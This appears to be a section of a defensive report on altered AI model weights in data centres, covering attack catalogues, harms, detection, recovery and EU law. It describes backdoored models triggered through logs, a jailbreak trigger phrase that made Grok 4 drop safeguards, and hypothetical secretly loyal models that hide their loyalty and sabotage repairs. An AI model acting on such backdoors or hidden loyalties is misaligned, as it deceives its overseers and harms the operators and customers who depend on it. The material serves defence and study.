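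*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND guide for developers and security teams, scores six kinds of attack for difficulty and consequence. It rates *Model Manipulation*, the category that covers weight tampering, as moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. According to the guide, such attacks have become easier because open model repositories have grown and there is a lack of good ways to verify where a model came from. The harms the guide lists are lost intellectual property, compromised systems, disruption while staff replace and recheck models, and legal or reputational damage if altered models end up in customers' products.

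Under the scoring criteria in RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), any attack that compromises a system's integrity counts as high consequence, so nearly all weight tampering qualifies. The criteria also rate attacks that need "deep model access (e.g., weights)" as high difficulty, which fits weight tampering less well. The category is probably too broad for one difficulty score, because it includes both publishing an altered copy of an open model, which takes little skill, and editing the weights on a guarded server, which takes a lot.

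*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks from experimental research into eleven types and links each type to its reported effects. For example, Rowhammer can make a model malfunction or leak its weights, and tampering with the model can waste computing power or distort the explanations it gives for its answers. These links are good evidence of what an attack can do, but not of how likely the attack is. The paper also assumes that ordinary protection against intruders is already in place, so it leaves out stolen passwords, which are probably the easiest way to reach the weights.

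The second edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) adds 64 papers. It now lists both attacks on GPU memory and the distribution of malicious models among the causes of malfunction.

Two widely used catalogues classify attacks without rating their severity. NIST's taxonomy has three entries for model poisoning, under availability, integrity and the supply chain. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, has entries for backdoored models, compromised models in the supply chain and "cost harvesting", which means running up a victim's computing bill. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their list with both, they found no match for Rowhammer in ATLAS, and the closest match in NIST's taxonomy was model extraction, a form of theft. An operator using either catalogue could easily overlook Rowhammer bit flips that change a model's behaviour.

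*Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research, is the only one of these analyses devoted to data centres. It lists four threats: model compromise and theft, data poisoning, disruption of power and cooling, and tampered hardware or software from suppliers. Its three hypothetical scenarios are an attack on a cooling system, the theft of a model and the poisoning of fraud-detection data. It mentions altered weights only briefly, in the theft scenario, where the thieves might also plant a backdoor.

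| Analysis | Treatment of altered weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Moderate difficulty, high consequence | Scores against written criteria |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Malfunction, leaks, distorted explanations and wasted computing | Published attacks, mostly experiments |
| NIST | Three entries, with no severity rating | A review of more than 400 references |
| MITRE ATLAS | Several entries, with no severity rating | Attack scenarios seen in real deployments |
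| TRENDS Research | Part of one of four threats | Literature, a comparison of policies and imagined scenarios |

The categories are still changing. Another RAND study, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., July 2026), identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI, most of them unlike ordinary software flaws.

### Short-term harms

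Short-term harms begin when the altered model starts handling requests, and new ones mostly stop when the operator restores it.

Loss of service is the simplest harm. Suppose a data centre's support assistant runs as 20 replicas, and an attacker damages the checkpoint so badly that the model writes nonsense. Every replica that loads the checkpoint fails the same way. The servers still respond to health checks, so the operator may first hear of the problem from customers. If the operator has a clean copy of the weights, recovery could take minutes.

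Wrong answers that cause no obvious fault can do harm for much longer. An engineer might ask the assistant for the highest safe air temperature for a type of server, get an answer that is five degrees too high and enter it into the cooling controls. The servers then run hot for months and more parts fail, but nothing crashes and nobody has a reason to suspect the model. Eclypsium's demonstration altered a model's medical and political answers, which makes it credible that an attack could also produce a wrong temperature. The damage would follow only if the engineer used that figure without checking the manual.

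In other cases, software acts on the model's output with no engineer involved. Suppose an automated system replaces only the disks that a model predicts will fail. An altered model rates a batch of worn disks as healthy, so they stay in use. The storage system keeps three copies of each file, but because the disks are the same age, several fail within days of each other, before the system can make new copies. Some files are permanently lost, even though the model is easy to restore.

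An altered coding model can leave weaknesses in the software it writes. For example, an operator might ask the model for a script to set up the network that connects its servers' BMCs. The script might work but also let customers' machines reach that network, so an attacker who rented one server could try to break into all the others. Dave Banerjee's essay *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to insert vulnerabilities into code. An attacker could train a model in the same way and swap it for the real one.

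A model with altered weights could also leak data, but only if it can both read secrets and send text outside the company. For example, a fault-finding agent often reads logs that contain passwords. If it also writes support tickets that customers can see, an altered version could copy a password into one.

The last short-term harm is a larger computing bill. *BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that, like Groundhog, flips a few bits to make a model write longer answers. Suppose a service runs 200 replicas at 40% capacity, which is 80 replicas' worth of work. If the answers become three times as long and the work grows in proportion, the service needs 240 replicas. The operator has to rent at least 40 more or let requests queue, so the attack can also cause a loss of service.

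### Long-term harms

A backdoor can last as long as the operator uses the altered weights. Backdoors that Anthropic planted survived standard safety training, so further training does not reliably remove them. The attacker also needs a way to deliver the trigger, which may be easy in a data centre because outsiders can get their own text into a company's logs, as the AIOps experiments showed. Someone who had altered a repair agent could send a trigger through the logs months later, and the agent might then disable an alarm or open a firewall.

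Analysts disagree about how much harm one backdoor could do. In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, describes a backdoor in a widely used model as having "unlimited reach". Banerjee is more doubtful, arguing that a backdoor that activates in all American code would probably show up in testing before release, while one that needs an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only systems that contain the phrase. However, an attacker who has already broken into a few important systems could put the phrase there. Banerjee's view seems more realistic because developers' tests are more likely to set off common triggers.

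Backdoors have already reached public models through training data. According to Banerjee's essay, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted so many prompts on X for bypassing AI safeguards that Grok 4, which was trained on X data, dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". The essay calls this inadvertent and says there is no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne, however, write that he placed malicious text in such repositories and that this text gave DeepSeek R1 a backdoor. The accounts conflict on what he did deliberately, but neither case involved changing the weights of a finished model.

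Rebuilding and rechecking affected systems can take far more work than replacing the weights. Suppose an operator discovers that someone altered its configuration model at some point in the past 90 days. The model made 40 changes a day, so there are 3,600 to review. At half an hour each, that is 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one engineer. If the operator could prove that the weights were still unaltered a week ago, it would have only 280 changes to review, which would take 140 hours. These figures are illustrative, but they show that much of the work comes from not knowing when the alteration happened.

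An attack can also damage confidence in copies that nobody altered. If a cloud company announces that someone tampered with one copy of a shared base model, each customer will want to know whether its own customised version is safe. Customers may not be able to find out by questioning the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with the weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. Cloud customers usually have only that second kind of access, so they would have to trust the company or pay to move elsewhere.

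Legal and reputational damage could follow if customers suffer a loss. For example, a data-centre company might sell hospitals a monitoring service, and an altered model might miss an overheating server. A hospital that lost access to its records for a day as a result could claim compensation. The company might try to pass the claim on to the model's supplier, but without a log of who changed the model file, it would struggle to prove where the fault arose.

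The most serious long-term claim comes from Banerjee (2026), who writes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that a state which subverted a widely used American model could gain "substantial geopolitical leverage" without the US noticing. For example, it might put a backdoor in a repair model that many data centres use, wait for a crisis, and then trigger the agents running it to take servers out of service at several companies at once.

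Such a backdoor would work better as a surprise than as a threat, because a government that threatened to use it would prompt operators to replace the model. Stuxnet, malware that Banerjee's earlier essay mentions and that is widely attributed to the US and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. It is evidence that states will secretly sabotage equipment through its control software, but it involved no AI model.

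### The evidence for each harm

The middle column of this table refers only to altered weights. None of the harms qualifies as "seen in an incident" by that standard, although several have occurred from other causes.

| Harm | From altered weights | Basis and closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Shown in a laboratory | Bit flips reduced models to guessing. Accidents have caused large outages, including Cloudflare's. |
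| Silently wrong answers | Shown in a laboratory | Researchers planted false answers. In the Cloudflare outage, older software gave wrong bot scores by accident. |
| Wrong operational decisions | Inferred | AWS software removed working equipment in October 2025 because of false health reports. |
| Insecure code | Shown in a laboratory | Anthropic trained models to write it. |
| Leaked data | Inferred | The model would need access to secrets and a way to send them out. |
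| Inflated computing cost | Shown in a laboratory | Simulated bit flips made answers longer. Specially designed prompts can also waste computing. |
| Persistent hidden behaviour | Shown in a laboratory | Planted backdoors survived safety training. Grok 4 picked one up from its training data. |
| Rebuilding and rechecking | Inferred | RAND lists this harm. Sysdig has estimated the cost of rebuilding models after ransomware. |
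| Loss of confidence in a model's origin | Inferred | Auditors without the weights failed to find a hidden goal. |
| Legal and reputational damage | Inferred | RAND lists this harm without giving a case. |
| Strategic leverage | Inferred | Stuxnet shows that states sabotage equipment covertly, without AI. |

The evidence is better for short-term harms, partly because they are easier to test. A researcher can measure a model's accuracy in an afternoon, but would need months and a real company to measure lost trust.

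### Should integrity get as much attention as theft?

In *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough*, Banerjee argues that even perfect protection against theft, the aim of the RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, would not rule out tampering with the model or its training data. He first published the piece in The Substrate, a newsletter from the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

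Altering a model can affect all of its developer's customers, whereas stealing it leaves the model they use unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne point out that companies already work hard to prevent outages because outages immediately cost them revenue. A silent alteration may cost a company nothing until someone discovers it, so the commercial incentive to prevent it may be weaker.

As dependence on AI grows, tampering with model weights could do more harm. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures show that government relies more on AI, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried to tamper with the models it uses.

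In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, Schneier goes further and predicts that integrity will matter more than confidentiality or availability. He is writing about internet data in general, so his prediction supports the principle but is not evidence about attacks on weights.

Most of Banerjee's argument concerns poisoned training data. He gives direct edits to weights a lower priority, except for model swaps, though he suspects that some developers are moving too fast to check for such edits. The case for equal attention is therefore strongest for training pipelines, widely used models and models with public weights.

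### Hidden loyalty to an attacker

A model secretly loyal to an attacker would look for ways to help the attacker and hide that it was doing so. An ordinary backdoor does only what its designer chose in advance, but a secretly loyal model used to repair data-centre faults could choose which faults to ignore and whose servers to slow down, and judge when somebody might notice.

Banerjee argues that this could cause a catastrophe only if the model is loyal, conceals its loyalty, and has enough ability and access to act on it, all at the same time. He expects all three conditions to become possible within the next few years. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the necessary awareness, intelligence and independence, but models have improved quickly since then.

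The argument also depends on two assumptions about training, which Banerjee finds plausible but uncertain. The first is that developers can reliably give a model a lasting disposition, since otherwise the attacker could not trust the model. The second is that outsiders would find it hard to prove that the disposition was there. If they could prove it easily, the developer could find the loyalty and remove it.

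Banerjee thinks defenders have an easier task with a secretly loyal model than with one that develops harmful goals by itself. Investigators can test for loyalty to each person or government that a model might plausibly serve, because there are relatively few of them. Different companies' models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so one company's model can check another's. He also expects the attacker to ask an AI research assistant to do the work, which would leave a request in the company's chat logs.

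The developer would lose that last advantage if the attacker trained the loyal model elsewhere and then replaced the real weights, because the developer's logs would contain no such request. Protecting the files and servers that hold the approved weights therefore matters even to a developer that watches its own researchers closely.

### Why most attackers would choose something else

Ordinary intrusion is cheaper and easier for most attackers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that, for an attacker with access, conventional cyberattacks on a system's AI component are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. Someone who has entered a company's network can steal its data or demand a ransom without learning how its model works.

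Banerjee and Aarne agree about criminals. They leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats because theft and ransomware pay better. They consider one possible exception, in which an attacker biases a model that investment firms use and buys the shares it will recommend. But the attacker could not predict how much traders would rely on the model, and regulators watch for unusual trades.

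Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers. A state may want lasting influence more than money, and it can wait. It still risks retaliation if investigators trace the attack, and it may not want to use up a rare software flaw when the result is uncertain. Insiders, whom they rate as moderately likely attackers, may already have the necessary access.

The objection is most convincing for attacks that require rare skills, such as finding and flipping specific bits in GPU memory. It is weaker for replacing a model file, because an ordinary intrusion that gains write access completes most of the steps needed. The intruder can then choose to steal, encrypt or alter what they find.

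### Claims about cascades across sectors

Forecasts of damage across whole economies have the weakest support. In one scenario from TRENDS Research, attackers tamper with a regional data centre's cooling and flood its services with traffic. The GPUs shut down, payment systems stop, delivery companies cannot update their routes and some hospitals lose an AI tool for deciding which patients to treat first.

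TRENDS Research used no quantitative model of how these sectors depend on one another. Some of its references also don't appear to support its claims, though the claims could still be true. It cites a paper on edge computing (processing data near the devices that produce it) for the claim that a breach could spread across industries and borders. It cites an article on viral marketing for the claim that changes to a model could go unnoticed for a long time.

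Pleasants writes in Small Wars Journal that one operation could compromise healthcare, finance, logistics and military planning together. He bases this on an analogy with Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit that tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine in October 2022 during missile strikes. That attack shows how a patient state can use operators' own control software to attack them. But it targeted the power system and involved no AI model, so it does not show that altering a model would disrupt several sectors.

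Whether a cascade is plausible depends on the kind of harm. The AWS and Cloudflare outages are evidence that losing one service can disrupt many others, but both companies restored service within about a day. Even the TRENDS scenario includes backup data centres, although they lack the capacity to take over all the work.

Wrong answers that go unnoticed would spread less easily, because hospitals, banks and delivery companies would all have to use the same altered weights, and the change would have to affect their very different tasks without showing up in general tests. In the bit-flip experiments, broad changes tended to damage the model visibly, while subtle ones affected the answers to only a few questions.

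Banerjee suggests that if many AI agents run on the same backdoored model, one that encounters the trigger could repeat it in messages to others, which could then pass it on. He presents this as a quick idea that he hasn't fully tested. In a data centre, the attack would require repair agents that read one another's messages and can act on them without approval.

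## Detecting altered weights and restoring the model

Most harms from an altered model grow the longer it stays in service. An operator can check for changes when the model's files arrive, when a server loads them and while the model runs. A model that passes one check can still be altered before the next.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, calculates a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of a checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An operator who knows the hash of the approved checkpoint can therefore detect any change to the file.

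The operator also needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash, because an attacker who can overwrite a checkpoint in a storage bucket can probably overwrite a hash stored next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The attacker can calculate a hash for the altered file but cannot sign it without the private key.

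*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign AI models. The signing program hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It then signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if any listed file changes.

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature protects only customers who check it, which requires downloading the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then running the verification tool. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend checking signatures when someone uploads a model to a repository, selects it for deployment or uses it to build another model.

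Some publishers sign only the weights, so checking the signature would not detect a changed chat template, as in the attack on NemoClaw. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that gets past partial signing. Signing and verifying the whole release would stop it, but open model repositories rarely do this.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not reveal a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the backdoor was already in the files when the developer signed them.

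### When the operator runs a converted copy

A signature on the original model doesn't cover a quantised copy, which often comes from a third party. That third party can sign the copy, but a dishonest one can also sign an altered model.

To check the copy, the operator would have to repeat the conversion exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a GGUF weight file, none recorded enough information for an outsider to do this. This is partly because the format has no field for the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings.

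These settings matter because the conversion program searches for the best scale factor for each block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can lead it to a different one. Some processors multiply and add in a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. Turning off single-step arithmetic with a compiler setting gave identical files on the machines that Liu and Tsai tested. It made the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, only 0.06% worse. But llama.cpp, the widely used conversion program they studied, leaves single-step arithmetic on by default.

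Exact comparison can work when the publisher discloses everything needed to reproduce the file. Liu and Tsai took eight quantised files from four repositories and supplied the missing settings. They reproduced seven bit for bit on x86 processors, the usual type in servers.

Allowing for small differences makes the check much weaker. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed edits among the differences that honest conversions produce. A targeted edit was even harder to detect. When Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests flagged the change. The method worked on only two of the three prompts they tried, but an operator who accepts an approximate match is still taking a real risk.

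### Checks when a server loads the model

The server should also check the model file each time it loads it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains why many servers don't, based on a study of KServe, a widely used platform for running models in data centres. When a new replica starts, a small program downloads the model from storage. The platform's usual security checks run before this download, so they cover the model's address but not its contents.

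Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to the download program, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published the paper. Calculating the hash while downloading a 140 GB model added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, which is too little to justify leaving the check out. Reading the file again afterwards to calculate the hash added 53%.

The details of the check matter too:

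- The server has to refuse to start if the signature is missing. Otherwise an attacker can simply delete it.
- Older versions of a model have valid signatures as well. An attacker could put back a version with a known weakness, so the operator should specify the exact version or hash.
- If only the serving software restarts, KServe doesn't run the download program again. The software reuses the local files without a new check.

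### What attestation proves

An attacker who controls the host can replace the program that checks the weights with one that always reports success. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The hardware hashes the software that the machine starts and signs the hashes with a key that the attacker should not be able to extract. Another computer compares the hashes with approved values before it trusts the machine.

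Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to combine attestation with confidential computing:

1. The weights stay encrypted in storage.
2. The protected program on the server sends its signed measurements to a key service.
3. The key service checks them and releases the decryption key only to an approved program.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

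This keeps the weights secret, but the measurements cover only the program that loads them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same loader can serve many different models. A successful attestation therefore shows that the approved loader is running, but not that it has loaded the approved model. To show that as well, the loader has to verify the weights' hash or signature and include the result in its signed evidence.

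NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also concentrates on secrecy. Most of the attacks it says confidential computing stops are attempts to read data, such as an administrator reading protected memory or an intruder taking unencrypted weights from a disk. It excludes flaws in the serving software, malicious software supplied by the model's provider, a compromised key-service administrator and physical attacks.

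The isolation should still make tampering harder, because it stops the host's kernel from overwriting the weights, but it helps little if the loader starts with the wrong weights.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a server obtains the decryption key. The server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The server's processor, and its GPU if required, then sign evidence that ties the challenge to the software now running. The broker checks that evidence, including whether it is fresh and whether any certificates have been revoked, before it releases the key. The single-use challenge stops an attacker from replaying evidence from an earlier,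 clean start.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration only runs the broker and the server's part in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so even if they all pass, users still have to test the machine they plan to use.

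The standard mainly defends against misuse by whoever receives the weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer". It helps against tampering only insofar as the broker withholds keys from a server with altered software. But a broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from the chip, and Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware.

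### Rechecking the weights in memory

To detect a change made after loading, the operator has to check the running copy. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes calculating the hashes on the GPU, where the weights already are. Hashing a 100 GB model on the central processor can take several minutes, and someone could still alter the weights after that, while they are being copied to the GPU.

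The design can use today's GPUs, but the paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features that need future Intel hardware. Without these features, an attacker who controls the host might be able to falsify the result. The paper also aims to hash each gigabyte in under a millisecond. This looks optimistic because it means hashing more than a terabyte per second, about as fast as the paper says a GPU can read its memory.

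An operator can reduce the work by checking a random sample. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and one of them is wrong and stays wrong. Every minute, a program compares a random 1% of the weights, or 700 million, with trusted values. Each check has a 0.01 chance of including the wrong weight, so it takes 1 / 0.01 = 100 minutes on average to find it. The chance of having found it after t minutes is:

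P = 1 − 0.99ᵗ

The chance of having detected the alteration is 50% after 69 minutes, 63% after 100 minutes and 95% after about five hours. Detection takes 100 minutes on average, and a replica that answers 50 requests a second would handle 300,000 requests in that time.

Checking the weights in a fixed order would be faster, finding an altered weight after about 50 minutes on average and 100 at most. However, an attacker who knew the order could change a weight just after it was checked and restore it before it was checked again. Random sampling prevents attackers from timing changes this way, but a change that lasts for only one check still has a 99% chance of going undetected.

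Larger alterations are much easier to find. Liu and Tsai give the standard formula for sampling k items out of N when m of them are wrong:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. If 100 of the 70 billion weights are wrong, a single 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. An edit made with a method like ROME, which can change millions of weights, would almost certainly show up in the first minute. Sampling is weakest against the single bit flips that SBFA and OneFlip use.

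### Test inputs and LM-Fix

Another way to detect altered weights is to run a fixed test input through the model and check whether the result has changed. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers from the model's last layer with those saved when the model was clean. Any difference counts as a fault, so the test doesn't need to judge the model's answer. It can run after every request, before the user receives the response.

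They flipped random single bits in ten language models with between 1 billion and 30 billion weights, 500,000 times per model. Longer test inputs caught more flips but slowed the service more:

| Length of test input | Single flips detected, across the ten models | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
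| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but with 200 tokens the rate was below 94% for five of the ten models. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. LM-Fix also caught every instance of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to weaken a model's refusals, though this was tested on only one model. Neither attack was designed to evade LM-Fix, and an attacker who knew the test input could look for flips that leave its result unchanged.

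LM-Fix can also repair the weights without a full reload. It finds the damaged layer, then the damaged rows and columns, and calculates the original values from saved totals. For example, suppose three weights are stored as the whole numbers 12, 7 and 30, with a saved total of 49. If a bit flip turns the 7 into 71 and LM-Fix has identified the wrong number, the original must be 49 − 12 − 30 = 7. With more saved totals, it can restore up to 50 weights per layer. This takes extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size.

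Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model, but they don't give the time in seconds. If a reload took five minutes, the repair would take less than three seconds. Fast repair is useful after a random memory error, but after an attack, the attacker may be able to flip the same bits again.

### Why test inputs miss a backdoor

A test can reveal altered weights only if they affect its result. In the OneFlip example, the altered weight makes too little difference on an ordinary image to change the label, so a test that checks only the label misses it. An exact comparison like LM-Fix's could catch it, unless the neuron feeding that weight outputs zero for the test image. In that case, the weight contributes nothing to the result, whether or not it has been altered.

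The operator can't rule out a hidden trigger by testing every possible one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases. Tests can also miss altered weights in a mixture-of-experts model, because each input uses only the experts that the router selects. Comparing hashes of the weights avoids both problems, since a hash covers a weight whether or not the model is using it.

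### Range limits and built-in error correction

Range limits take less computation to check. The operator records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and treats anything outside that range as an error. This would catch a bit flip that makes a weight enormous, but not SBFA's flips, which stay within the layer's normal range. Range limits are useful against random errors but do little against an attacker who knows about them.

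Some newer defences are designed to make the model itself withstand bit flips. *SANAI* (2026) hides error-correcting data inside the weights, which takes no extra memory. In one test with a random error rate of 8%, a protected Qwen model kept a perplexity of 8.32 (lower is better), compared with about a million without protection. SANAI also cut the success rate of a targeted attack to nearly zero in almost all cases. Codes like this can correct only a limited number of errors in each group of weights, so rewriting a whole matrix would probably overwhelm them. Other recent proposals include *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which requires no retraining, and *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for finding and repairing flipped bits.

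### Changes outside the weights

A model with intact weights can still give altered answers if someone changes other data it uses. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, the serving software saves its calculations for that text and reuses them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated bit flips in this saved data. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions in each number nearly always left the model's text coherent, but often changed its wording or facts.

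The researchers added a hash check each time vLLM, the serving software they studied, reused the shared data. The check caught all 120 bit flips they injected, with no false alarms and no measurable slowdown. The speed test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory, so the check would slow an ordinary GPU server more. A flip just after the check could still affect one batch of requests. vLLM's developers declined the proposed fix because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to hit a chosen block of this shared data.

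### Restoring the model

Reloading the weights is only one part of recovery. If the operator suspects an attack, a sensible order would be:

1. **Isolate the server.** The operator sends its traffic elsewhere and cuts its network connections, but leaves it switched on. A restart would erase any change that exists only in memory. Comparing a copy of that memory with the approved checkpoint can show what kind of attack took place. A single flipped bit points to a hardware fault or Rowhammer, while changes across a whole matrix point to someone with write access.
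2. **Close the way in.** This could mean replacing stolen credentials, removing another tenant from the GPU or fixing a flaw in the serving software.
3. **Check the host and its firmware.** Reinstalling the operating system leaves altered firmware in place, so the operator should use a different machine until someone has checked or reinstalled it.
4. **Load a trusted checkpoint.** It should come from storage that the attacker could not write to, and the operator should verify both its signature and its version.
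5. **Trace the affected outputs.** Logs should show which replica answered each request and which checkpoint it had loaded. The last clean check limits how far back the review has to go.
6. **Find the descendant models.** These include quantised copies, customised versions and students trained on the altered model's output.

The fourth step can be slow. In Kliukovkin's tests, a new replica of a 140 GB model took 40.7 minutes to start from cloud storage and 11.7 seconds from a copy already on the server. Faster disks would reduce the first figure, and loading a real model onto GPUs would add to both. After a break-in, using the local copy is riskier because the attacker may have altered it.

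Reloading a clean checkpoint may not restore the model if the software that runs it is compromised. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrates this in a laboratory, with a malicious library added to the Python software that ran a small language model. Each time the model started, the library used ROME to rewrite the model's weights in GPU memory, and the model gave a false answer about the Moon landing. The checkpoint on disk never changed, and reloading it with the same software would have repeated the attack. Stojaczyk and Tinoco have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that traces work on the GPU back to the code that requested it. However, the attack uses well-known methods and is credible.

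| What happened | Is a reload enough? | What else the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A random memory error flipped a bit | Usually | Replace the hardware if it happens again |
| Another tenant flipped bits with Rowhammer | No | Separate the tenants, and check whether the attacker reached the host |
| Someone altered the stored checkpoint | No, because the server would load the altered file again | Restore the file from a clean copy and remove the attacker's access |
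| Malicious software rewrites the weights at startup | No | Rebuild the server's software from trusted sources |
| Someone altered the firmware | No | Reinstall the firmware or replace the machine |
| The backdoor was already in the approved model | No | Go back to an earlier model or retrain |

In the first case, a reload restores the model but does not correct the answers it has already given. The operator can send logged requests to the clean model and compare the responses. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so reviewers should look for differences in meaning rather than wording, starting with requests that led to a change in a real system. An operator who repairs the weights without restarting the software also needs to clear saved calculations for shared prompts, since the altered weights may have produced them.

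Models derived from an altered model need their own checks. An operator can make a new quantised copy from the clean checkpoint fairly quickly, but a student model may need retraining, because its weights never matched the teacher's and there is no clean version to compare it with.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning. Weight tampering fits this description well, although the article doesn't require any particular method, such as signing.

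However, these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed the technical standards to be ready first.

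Many data-centre models will fall outside Article 15 even then. Annex III includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, and the Act's introduction gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. A model that prevents dangerous overheating might qualify, but a support assistant or a cooling model that only saves energy probably would not.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention altered weights separately. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, covers cloud and data-centre companies. It defines security to include the integrity of stored and processed data, which would include a customer's model weights. These companies must manage security risks and send the authorities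 an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.
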